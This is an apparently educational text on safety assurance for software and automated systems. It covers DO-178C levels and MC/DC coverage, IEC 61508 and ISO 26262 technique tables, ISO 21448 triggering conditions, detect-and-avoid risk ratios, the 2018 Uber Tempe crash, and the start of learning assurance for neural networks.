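Testing every case is rarely possible. A program with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. For high-risk drones, EASA lets designers rely on exhaustive tests and inspection only for simple systems, and a system that contains software does not count as simple. For other systems, EASA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected their mistakes.

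### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, sets objectives but lets developers choose how to meet them. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the number of objectives at each level. The table lists these numbers beside the highest permitted rate of the corresponding failure condition for large aircraft.

| Level | Failure condition | Highest rate per flight hour | Objectives | Of which verification | What the tests must exercise |
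|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 43 | Each condition's own effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 41 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 34 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | 9 | All requirements, but no set share of the code |
| E | No safety effect | No limit | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The largest step in required work is from level D to level C. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), works out what each level adds. At level D, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements match what the aircraft system needs and that the finished program meets them, but nobody has to review the source code. At level C, developers must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and check those requirements, the software's architecture and the source code.

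Developers have to link all these layers, a practice called traceability. For example, a drone's parachute may have to open automatically after a loss of control. A high-level requirement might be that the software opens the parachute if the motor has stopped and the drone is falling too fast or tumbling. Low-level requirements then set what speed counts as too fast and how often the software checks it. A reviewer can follow the links down to the code and tests to find requirements that nobody implemented, or up from the code to find functions that nobody asked for.

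For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, counts 33 such objectives at level A, 21 at level B and eight at level C.

### Moving from level C to level B

Suppose a team has finished the parachute software to level C and a customer asks for level B. The team must then meet seven more objectives. Three are that the requirements and architecture suit the computer that will run the program, and three are that the low-level requirements, architecture and code can be verified. The seventh is that the tests produce every outcome of every decision in the code.

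The independent checks will probably cost more. At level C, the programmer who wrote the code may also confirm that it meets the low-level requirements. At level B, a colleague has to confirm this and also check that both layers of requirements are accurate and consistent, that the algorithms are accurate, and that the tests covered what they should. In all, level B requires independence for 13 more objectives than level C.

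Level A adds only two objectives: a stricter form of test coverage and a check on any machine code the compiler produced without a counterpart in the source code.

### One decision, four tests

The stricter form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The parachute program contains this decision:

open the parachute if (falling OR tumbling) AND motor stopped

A single test in which the parachute opens can execute every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs at least one test in which it opens and one in which it stays closed. For MC/DC, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) quotes the definition by Chilenski and Miller, under which each condition must "independently and correctly affect the outcome". Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

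| Test | Falling | Tumbling | Motor stopped | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Opens |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Opens |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Stays closed |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Stays closed |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether the drone is falling, tests 2 and 3 only in whether it is tumbling, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the motor has stopped. A decision with n separate conditions usually needs n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need about 11 tests instead of 1,024.

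If the programmer forgot the tumbling condition, the program would pass tests 1 and 3, which satisfy level B, but fail test 2. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of falling and tumbling" instead of "falling or tumbling", the program would pass all four tests with full MC/DC, but it would keep the parachute closed when the drone was falling and tumbling at once, which may well be the most common emergency. A tester working from the requirement would probably try that case anyway, but MC/DC can be achieved without it.

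Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. A gap suggests a missing requirement or behaviour that nobody specified, as *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that MC/DC therefore does more than ensure thorough testing. Developers can reach full coverage only if their requirements are almost as detailed as the code, and code that no requirement leads to shows up as a gap. A team that generated its tests from the code could report the same coverage without getting either benefit.

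Designers of drones for SAIL V and VI don't have to achieve MC/DC, since EASA assigns level B to their catastrophic failure conditions.

### Tables of techniques for industry and cars

IEC 61508 has tables showing how strongly it recommends each development technique at each SIL. A supplier who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and agree it with the assessor. ISO 26262 has similar tables for the four ASILs. For example, an informal walk-through of the code is highly recommended at ASIL A but has no recommendation at ASIL C, where the carmaker should formally inspect the code instead.

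The three standards grade test coverage in similar steps. The table uses the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

| Tests exercise | DO-178C requires it at | IEC 61508 highly recommends it at | ISO 26262 highly recommends it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement | Levels C, B and A | SIL 2 to 4 | ASIL A and B |
| Every outcome of every decision | Levels B and A | SIL 3 and 4 | ASIL B to D |
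| Each condition's own effect (MC/DC) | Level A | SIL 4 | ASIL D |

ISO lowers statement coverage from "highly recommended" to "recommended" at ASIL C and D, where tests that exercise every decision outcome normally cover every statement too.

IEC 61508 also gives each element, such as a computer with its program, a systematic capability from 1 to 4. This measures confidence that the element is free enough of systematic faults for the SIL with the same number, provided the user follows its safety manual. It limits the SIL that a supplier can claim, even if the hardware calculation supports a higher one. The site vehicle's two-channel stop function had a PFD of 0.00024, within the SIL 3 band, but if its program has a systematic capability of 2, the supplier can claim only SIL 2. The second channel doesn't help, because it runs the same program. IEC 61508 allows two elements of capability 2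 to count as capability 3 if they are sufficiently independent, but independence is hard to show for two programs written from one specification.

The draft third edition of the software part, which IEC circulated in 2025, keeps the technique tables and systematic capability. It also has an annex on how much confidence developers may place in compilers and other tools.

### From careful work to a low failure rate

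Standards set limits on failure rates and then grade software by the care that went into it. The reasoning that connects the two has two premises and a conclusion:

1. More rigorous work finds more faults.
2. A program with fewer faults fails dangerously less often.
3. Software developed to a higher grade therefore has a lower rate of dangerous failure.

The first premise is plausible for any single check. A second engineer will find mistakes that the author missed, and test 2 catches a mistake that level B testing can miss. It is harder to establish whether the whole set of objectives at each level finds more faults than the set at the level below. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, wrote that there was no public data on the defect rate of level A software under the previous edition of the guideline, or on differences between the levels.

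Daniels does quote one relevant result, which Andy German reported in 2003. German analyzed software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, using tools that examine code without running it. He found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B. This is weak evidence against the premise, because many anomalies are harmless and, by Rushby's count, level A then had only one more objective than level B. The programming language, which DO-178C does not prescribe, did make a difference. Code in C had consistently high anomaly rates, while the best language, a restricted form of Ada called SPARK, had one anomaly per 250 lines.

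Daniels proposed an experiment to fill the gap. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. Another would verify the same program to level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Both teams would record the defects they found and the effort they spent.

The second premise depends on which faults remain. Suppose one program has ten dangerous faults, each triggered once in ten million hours, and another has a single fault triggered once in 10,000 hours. The second program has a tenth as many faults but fails 100 times as often. Removing a fault without adding a new one never makes a program worse, but the benefit can range from negligible to enormous. Regulators do not require software to be free of faults. EASA lets a drone designer leave known problems in place at approval after assessing their effect on safety and showing that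 it is acceptable.

Even if both premises hold, they show only that a higher grade should mean fewer failures, not how many fewer. The permitted rate falls by a factor of 100 from level B to level A, and nobody has shown that two more objectives and 12 more independent checks reduce failures by that much. Rushby's criticism in *Scientific Certification* is that, because engineers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, "we'll show how hard we've tried". He adds in his slides that there is little evidence that more effort is better.

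### Confidence that there are no faults

Rushby credits Bertolino and Strigini, and separately Littlewood, with a different way to connect careful work with rare failure. They take the work as evidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability of that, and a faulty program would fail with probability f in each hour, then:

chance of no failure in n hours = p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

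Suppose p is 95 percent and a faulty program would fail once in 100,000 hours. A faulty program would almost certainly fail during the 90 million hours that a large fleet might fly, so the program's chance of never failing in that time is about 95 percent. A program known to fail once in a billion hours has only a 91 percent chance of running that long without failing. Yet the first program's expected failure rate when it enters service is 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one in two million hours, which is 500 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

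Which program is better depends on how one reads the rule. The FAA also describes a catastrophic failure condition in words, as one nobody expects to occur in the life of all aircraft of a type. The first program fits that description slightly better. But in the 5 percent of cases where it has a fault, the fleet would have about 900 failures unless somebody grounded it after the first.

Unlike the simple count of faults, this approach explains why evidence of correctness can matter for rare failures. It still requires a value for p, and DO-178C does not give one for any of its levels.

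### The argument left unstated in DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument that the objectives imply. The main argument is that the program is acceptably safe because a separate safety process has put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements, the high-level software requirements match those, and the finished program meets the high-level requirements. A second argument gives reasons to trust the first, such as good planning, controlled changes, independent checks and thorough tests.

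Everything that level A adds to level B belongs to the second line. Developers of a level A program therefore need better grounds for believing that it is correct, but the program doesn't have to be correct in a stricter sense.

Holloway and Graydon found few explanations of why a particular set of objectives is enough. For most steps, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents gave a reason, so they could write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient. They reported that the committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on the reasons for them, and even less on why an objective applied at one level and not another.

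An objective can be useful without a written reason, since engineers often learn what works before they can explain it. But changing it is risky, because a company that wants to drop an expensive objective, or replace it with a new method, can't tell what the new method has to achieve.

### Aviation's service record

Defenders of DO-178C can point to its results. In 2014, Daniels noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. According to Rushby, warning systems that depend on software have also largely eliminated crashes in which pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground, which once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

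Graydon and Holloway found this argument unconvincing in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, their paper on a 2014 workshop about whether such standards work. Companies that follow the standard may build safe software because they are careful, rather than because of the standard. Several participants thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. No one has measured the correlation between following the standard and building safe software, which would be difficult because companies keep their defect records private, serious accidents are rare, and assessors differ in strictness.

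The workshop did not settle what it means for a standard to work. A standard might limit uncertainty about a program's behaviour, prevent particular known mistakes, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give assessors the power to insist on improvements. Each meaning requires a different study. One proposal was to check whether software at higher grades has fewer dangerous faults, which would test the first premise directly.

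Rushby thinks the standard seems effective, but he also lists other likely causes of the good record. Aircraft change slowly, investigators study every accident, and a few experienced companies do most of the work under close supervision. Pilots have helped too. In 2005, a Boeing 777 made manoeuvres that nobody had commanded. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes this to a software error that let a navigation unit accept data from a failed accelerometer. Daniels notes that the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

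The record is therefore weak evidence of how well DO-178C would work at a new drone company that has none of that experience and whose aircraft carry no pilot.

### Formal proof

Developers can also prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. RTCA's supplement DO-333 explains how to use such proofs as evidence under DO-178C. A proof would catch the "exactly one of" mistake in the parachute program, and it would cover every combination of speed and rotation that the sensors can report, while tests can cover only a few.

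The proof would not show that the specified falling speed was sensible or that the sensor readings were correct. A proof about source code also does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly. A proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. A tool that checks for numbers too large to convert would have flagged the unprotected value in Ariane 5's software, unless engineers had told it to assume the range of values from Ariane 4.

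In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate much of the work. An engineer writes requirements in a restricted form of English, and tools translate them into mathematical statements and check these against a model of the robot's software. When the model changes, the tools can repeat the checks and update the evidence. The case studies include a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The proofs apply only to the model, so a programmer can still make a mistake when turning it into code. *DesCert* (2022) addresses this gap by making a separate claim for each stage, from requirements through source code to object code. For the last stage, it relies on tests generated from the requirements and run on the object code.

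### Credit for proven use

A company may already have a program with years of trouble-free service. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that DO-178C has a section on service history, which covers whether the history is relevant and sufficient, and how the company collected and analysed problem reports.

For drones at SAIL V and VI, EASA usually accepts a good service history of similar equipment as evidence for major failure conditions. The designer must own the data or have an agreement to use it, and must show that the design and operating conditions are closely similar. Hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions require an analysis of the design.

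Service history shows only that a program worked in the situations it encountered. If a drone's parachute program has run for 100,000 flight hours and the drone has never lost control, that record is good evidence of how rarely the program opens the parachute by mistake, but almost no evidence of whether it would open the parachute when needed. Similarly, the alignment software in Ariane 5 had a good record from Ariane 4, but that rocket flew a different trajectory.

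### Overarching properties and the requirements themselves

The FAA has supported work on a more general alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives, known as the overarching properties. Holloway and Graydon described this in 2018 as an effort that might lead to an optional route to approval. There are three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what people actually need from the system.
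- Correctness: the system does what the definition says, under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the definition doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

For the parachute program, innocuity would rule out a leftover test routine that could open the parachute in flight. A developer could support correctness with tests, a proof or both. This freedom suits new technology, but the assessor must judge how much evidence is enough without the fixed minimum that a list of 71 objectives provides.

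The other methods assume intent, the property that the specified behavior is the behavior actually wanted. The parachute requirement is that the motor must have stopped before the parachute opens. If a faulty sensor reports that the motor is still running, the program will follow the requirement and keep the parachute closed while the drone falls. A program with full MC/DC coverage, a formal proof and years of good service could still do this. MCAS on the 737 MAX likewise did what Boeing had specified.

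Aircraft makers check requirements mainly under ARP4754B, the guideline for whole systems. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) offers further non-binding recommendations for applying it.

Daniels considers mistaken requirements a larger problem than mistaken code. He cites Peter Ladkin's collection of computer-related airliner incidents, in which most of the programs had correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. One of these incidents was the crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The software was designed to prevent the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air, and it blocked them for several seconds after touchdown because the sensors did not yet register a landing. The aircraft ran off the end of the wet runway.

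## When nothing is broken but the measure does not work

A measure can fail to protect people even when no part is broken and the code has no errors, as happened at Warsaw. For cars, ISO 21448 sets out how to show that a working measure can handle the situations it will encounter.

The standard starts from triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. For example, the reflective strips made some cars' emergency braking perform worse. The strips are the triggering condition, the system's poor detection of people wearing them is the weakness, and braking late or not at all is the hazardous behaviour.

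*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's steps. The carmaker specifies the system and lists the hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle. It may set a behaviour aside only if each resulting hazard is harmless or generally controllable. For the others, it decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches for weaknesses and triggering conditions. If it changes the design or restricts the system's use, it starts again from the specification, because a camera setting that works with reflective strips might work less well in fog. The remaining steps are testing, release and monitoring in service.

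### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car copes, and engineers check that it still does after each change | Engineers improve the system or restrict its use, then test the components and the whole car |
| **Unknown** | No harm results, but developers cannot cite these scenarios as evidence | Engineers search for them with exploratory drives and long fleet tests, and estimate the remaining risk |

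Discovering a hazardous scenario doesn't by itself make anyone safer. When a test shows that a car fails to detect pedestrians wearing reflective strips, the scenario becomes known, but the car keeps failing to detect them until the manufacturer changes something.

### How often a car may brake for nothing

The carmaker needs an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on the remaining risk. One common basis is a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes. ISO 21448 gives the example of emergency braking that activates without reason and causes a rear-end collision. The standard bases the limit on how often human drivers have such collisions.

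Suppose the drivers in a country travel 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million km. With a safety factor of two, the limit is one per 4 million km. Most false brakings don't cause a collision, so the carmaker may allow for that. If another car is close behind 20 percent of the time, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10 percent of those cases, one false braking in 50 causes a collision:

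permitted false brakings = (1 ÷ 4,000,000) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 1 per 80,000 km

This limit allows 50 times as many false brakings as a limit of one per 4 million km, but it depends on two estimates that may be wrong for this system. If reflections from other vehicles caused most of the radar's false brakings, they would cluster in dense traffic, where a car is nearly always close behind, and could cause up to five times as many collisions as the limit allows. Betschinske and colleagues warn about neglecting such dependencies.

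### The operational design domain

A claim about performance holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), the places, weather, traffic and speeds in which a system is designed to work. If a carmaker can't make its cameras reliable in snow, it can exclude snow from the ODD. This is often the cheapest way to deal with a known hazard, but something then has to prevent the car from driving in snow. ISO 21448 also requires the hazard analysis to cover conditions outside the ODD.

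Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 show how such limits work. According to the NTSB, Uber restricted them to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, to speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and to weather without heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage off a mapped route, but the human operator had to watch the weather. Uber set no restriction on lighting, so the cars also had to handle pedestrians at night.

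### Collision avoidance and the risk ratio

Aviation has the best-developed measure of this kind of performance. A detect-and-avoid system finds other aircraft and steers the drone away from them, or tells its pilot how to. Engineers rate it by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

Analysts can't use real collisions to measure how well a collision avoidance system works, so they simulate encounters between two aircraft. An encounter model, usually based on radar recordings, describes how aircraft in a given type of airspace approach each other, turn and climb. A computer uses the model to generate millions of encounters and runs each one with and without the system. Analysts usually count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

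Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without a drone's collision avoidance system. With the system, 80 of them still do, and analysts call these unresolved. In another 30 encounters, called induced, the aircraft would have passed safely, but the system steers the drone into a near-collision. The risk ratio is (80 + 30) ÷ 1,000, or 0.11. If the designer makes the system manoeuvre earlier, unresolved cases might fall to 60 and induced cases rise to 60. The ratio would then be 0.12, so the system would be worse overall although it resolved more of the original conflicts.

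An annex to EASA's (2024) rules for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight sets a maximum risk ratio for each air risk class, and SORA 2.5 refers applicants to the same annex.

| Air risk class | Highest risk ratio | Share of aircraft to detect | Permitted losses of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | No limit | No requirement | 1 per 100 flight hours |
| b | 0.66 | About 50 percent | 1 per 100 flight hours |
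| c | 0.33 | About 90 percent | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| d | 0.1 | As in industry standards for detect-and-avoid systems | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |

The power-line company flies in class b, so its system has to prevent only about a third of collisions. If it detects half of all aircraft and never induces a collision, it must avoid 68 percent of the collisions with aircraft it detects. In class c, with 90 percent detection, it would have to avoid 74 percent of them.

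The detection figures apply when nothing has failed, and in class b hardware failures matter little by comparison. If the company's system has a risk ratio of 0.66 while working and is unavailable for 1 percent of flight time, the overall ratio is 0.99 × 0.66 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.663. Hardware that never failed would lower it only to 0.66.

The system's ability to detect other aircraft depends on the equipment they carry. EASA gives the example of a drone that locates aircraft by their transponders, radio devices that reply to signals from radar and other aircraft. The drone cannot use this method to avoid an aircraft that has no transponder. The same system could therefore meet the limit among airliners but not near a gliding club, where some aircraft may not have transponders.

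The company also has to check that the whole response fits into the time available. In class b, EASA considers a 3-nautical-mile alert threshold compatible with data that arrive every 5 seconds and are up to 10 seconds old. It allows another 5 seconds for a command to reach the drone and up to a minute for the drone to descend to a safe height. But if the company's drone flies at 50 m/s and a light aircraft approaches it head-on at 60 m/s, they cover the 3 nautical miles in about 50 seconds. The delays can take up to 20 seconds, leaving as little as 30 for the pilot to decide and the drone to descend. A drone that needs the full minute to descend would be too slow.

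### What the 2026 simulations found

D'Silva (2026), in *RPAS accommodated operations non-segregated in airspace classes D to G*, presented trials of two systems for large drones that share airspace with light aircraft. ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, which is intended to replace TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. EUDAAS is a European detect-and-avoid system. For EUDAAS, the project required a risk ratio of at most 0.18, or 0.04 if the other aircraft also had a collision-avoidance system.

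EUDAAS missed these limits in most combinations of aircraft. Some risk ratios exceeded 10, meaning more than ten times as many near-collisions with the system as without it. Unresolved near-collisions would have happened without the system too, so they can account for at most 1 of that ratio. The system must therefore have induced nearly all of the near-collisions where the ratio was that high.

The companies that ran the simulations blamed the encounter models. Thales found that too many of the other aircraft turned, slowed, climbed or descended more sharply than is realistic in this airspace. There was so little data on aircraft without transponders that the first encounters involving them were synthetic. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that supplied the models, plans to revise the one based on radar data.

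The explanation that the test is at fault is plausible, since EUDAAS did at least as well as TCAS II in most of the same encounters. But anyone whose system fails can blame the test, so EUROCONTROL should justify each revision of the model with recordings of real traffic, and the systems still have to pass with the revised model.

The risk ratios calculated for ACAS Xu depend heavily on how encounters are weighted. Dangerous encounters are rare, so analysts simulate them more often than they occur and then weight each by its real frequency. Honeywell's unweighted counts gave risk ratios of 0.8 to 6.9 percent for near-collisions. Its weighted ratios, which covered both near-collisions and less serious losses of safe distance, ranged from 3.8 to 39 percent with one weighting method and from 8.8 to 546 percent with another. Honeywell called ACAS Xu very effective but recommended more work on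 the encounters and their weighting. Until that work is done, an applicant who quotes a single risk ratio for such a system should also state the encounter model and weighting method used.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A designer can usually make a measure miss fewer emergencies by letting it act on weaker evidence, but it will then act more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose that in a million kilometres a car meets ten emergencies and 100,000 harmless situations that look similar, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road. Suppose again that one false braking in 50 causes a rear-end collision. The table compares two settings of the car's emergency brakes.

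| Per million km | Brakes on strong evidence | Brakes on weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies missed | 2 | 0.5 |
| False brakings | 1 | 100 |
| Rear-end collisions from false braking | 0.02 | 2 |
| Missed emergencies plus rear-end collisions | 2.02 | 2.5 |

The weak-evidence setting misses a quarter as many emergencies but leads to more accidents in total, if every missed emergency causes an accident. It also brakes falsely eight times as often as the limit of once per 80,000 km. Someone who counts deaths instead of accidents might still prefer it, because hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than being bumped from behind. A better sensor could reduce both missed emergencies and false braking, while changing the setting reduces one and increases the other.

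People also respond to how a measure behaves. With the weak-evidence setting, a driver experiences more than ten false brakings for every real one and may well switch the system off, leaving it unable to respond to later emergencies. ACAS Xu has a similar problem. It first advises the pilot how to keep a safe distance, and orders an urgent manoeuvre only if the aircraft get too close. In one set of 1.4 million simulated encounters, the early advice appeared in about 85 percent and changed some 21 times per encounter. Honeywell considered this alert rate very high. Following the advice reduced the number of encounters with urgent alerts by 71 percent, a benefit that would be lost if the pilot learned to ignore it.

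### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of their test cars, a converted Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit. The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash, and the driving system had reported no fault during the trip.

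| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system also classified her as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and did not correctly predict her path |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
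| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The second ended, too late for the system to avoid a collision |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was roughly 100 m ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in a little over 40 m, even within the system's braking limits.

The system didn't brake because it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that type of object. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it could assume that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.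 According to an NTSB report quoted by WLRN (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. If full braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact.

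Under the limits, braking could increase by 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it could have slowed by about 3.6 m/s (½ × 5 × 1.2²), reducing its impact speed from 39 to roughly 31 mph. Herzberg might still have died, but at that speed the car would have had over a third less kinetic energy.

Uber's main protection in an emergency was the operator. Its procedures required her to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, but the system did not alert her when it began to hold back braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. People also learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent.

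Uber had weakened this protection by reducing the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras inside its cars but rarely checked the recordings. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were also inactive because they were designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. It also made the Volvo systems available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

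Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk were a known scenario, and four signs on the median prohibited crossing there. But the accident records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, so a company that looked for hazards only in those records would have missed this one.

### Estimating the unknown

No one has a generally accepted way to estimate the risk from hazardous scenarios that developers haven't found. A statistical method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a partial estimate. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 hazardous events, and engineers sort them into types. If 30 types occur only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 percent. This assumes that future driving resembles past driving and that the fleet records every event. The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. If they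 count all missed pedestrians at night as one type, the estimate may drop although the car is no safer. The method also doesn't measure how severe the new events will be.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the test driving that such estimates require. One is to split a rare event into a frequent trigger and the system's response to it. Suppose a car wrongly predicts a collision every 2,000 km and brakes for one in 40 of these predictions. It then brakes falsely once per 80,000 km, but engineers can measure the rate of false predictions with much less driving. To estimate the share that leads to braking, they may replay recordings from an older car through the new software. They then have to show that the older car's sensors produce the same mix of false predictions, and the researchers found no established way to correct the estimate if the mix differs.

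Another approach tests redundant sensors separately and combines the results. This is valid only if the same situation does not defeat both sensors, or if engineers have measured how often it does. Simulated driving could replace many real kilometres, but Betschinske and colleagues rated it not yet ready for this use. They concluded that all ten approaches had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. They called their ratings subjective, and the supplier Continental funded the work.

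*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence BMW used to get approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. The company estimated uncertainties from experiments, field data and expert knowledge, then ran simulations to calculate the remaining risk. It also tested how sensitive the result was to its inputs. This makes the assumptions visible, but sensitivity analysis can vary only what is in the model. A scenario that nobody identified affects the result only if the field data or the experts' margins happen to cover it.

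Other work sets more precise limits for known conditions. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a learned driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single noise limit was unnecessarily strict for four of them, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe errors. It does not set an acceptable level of risk for release. Using these limits also requires the car to identify which scenario it is in. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) notes a similar restriction in a study that covered only junctions and would need more research before it could be applied elsewhere.

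Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it. They therefore want manufacturers to keep checking the assumptions behind a release once the cars are on the road. If evidence shows that a manufacturer underestimated the risk, the manufacturer should reassess and update the system. In severe cases, it should take the whole fleet out of service until it has fixed the problem.

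## Components that learn from data

Uber's software had to classify what its sensors detected as a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. Engineers rarely write explicit rules for this, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that shows a person. Instead, they usually train a neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, developers supply labelled examples, such as photographs marked "person" or "no person". A training program then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels.

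Suppose the supplier of the building-site vehicle wants the stop function to use a camera and a network of this kind to recognise people. Aviation has a detailed procedure for judging such a component, although much of it is still in draft. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International are preparing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of a concept paper that sets out its own expectations. Neither document applies to a site vehicle, but the same steps could be used to judge its camera and network.

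### What training breaks

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes how a trained network breaks the links that DO-178C requires between requirements and code. A reviewer who finds a weight of 0.0173 in the network can't trace it to a requirement or tell whether 0.0174 would be better.

Code coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and all of them run for every image. A single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage, leaving no gaps that could reveal unintended functions.

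The network learns its behaviour from examples. If everyone in the training photographs wears a helmet, the network may learn to detect helmets and miss a visitor without one. This can happen even when the written requirement to detect people and all the code are correct.

| What DO-178C relies on | Why a trained network defeats it | What EASA expects instead |
|---|---|---|
| Links between requirements and code | No requirement determines an individual weight | Links from the network back to its data and training settings |
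| Review of the code against detailed requirements | The weights mean nothing to a reviewer | Checks on the data, and explanations of how the network reaches its results |
| Tests that exercise all the code | One input exercises everything | Tests across the operating conditions |
| Requirements that define the behaviour | The examples define much of it | Requirements for the data |

At level D, DO-178C asks for much less of this evidence anyway, so a learned component at that level has less to replace.

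### From operating conditions to a frozen network

EASA calls the replacement "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network works well enough on new data. The draft of ED-324 uses the same concept.

The supplier first defines the conditions in which the network must work. EASA calls these the network's operational design domain (ODD). This is more detailed than the description of the whole vehicle's operating conditions, and may include the camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes. It can also cover a narrower range of conditions. If the vehicle has to work in heavy rain and the network can't, another part of the system has to keep people safe in heavy rain.

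Next, the supplier writes requirements for the data. These cover each photograph's source, resolution and labelling accuracy, and how to protect the files from corruption. The data must also be complete and representative.

Completeness means that the examples cover the whole ODD. EASA describes one method of checking this, which is to divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the examples in each. With five ranges each for light, rain, distance and posture, there are 625 boxes. With ten such conditions, there are almost ten million, and a realistic set of examples would leave most of them empty.

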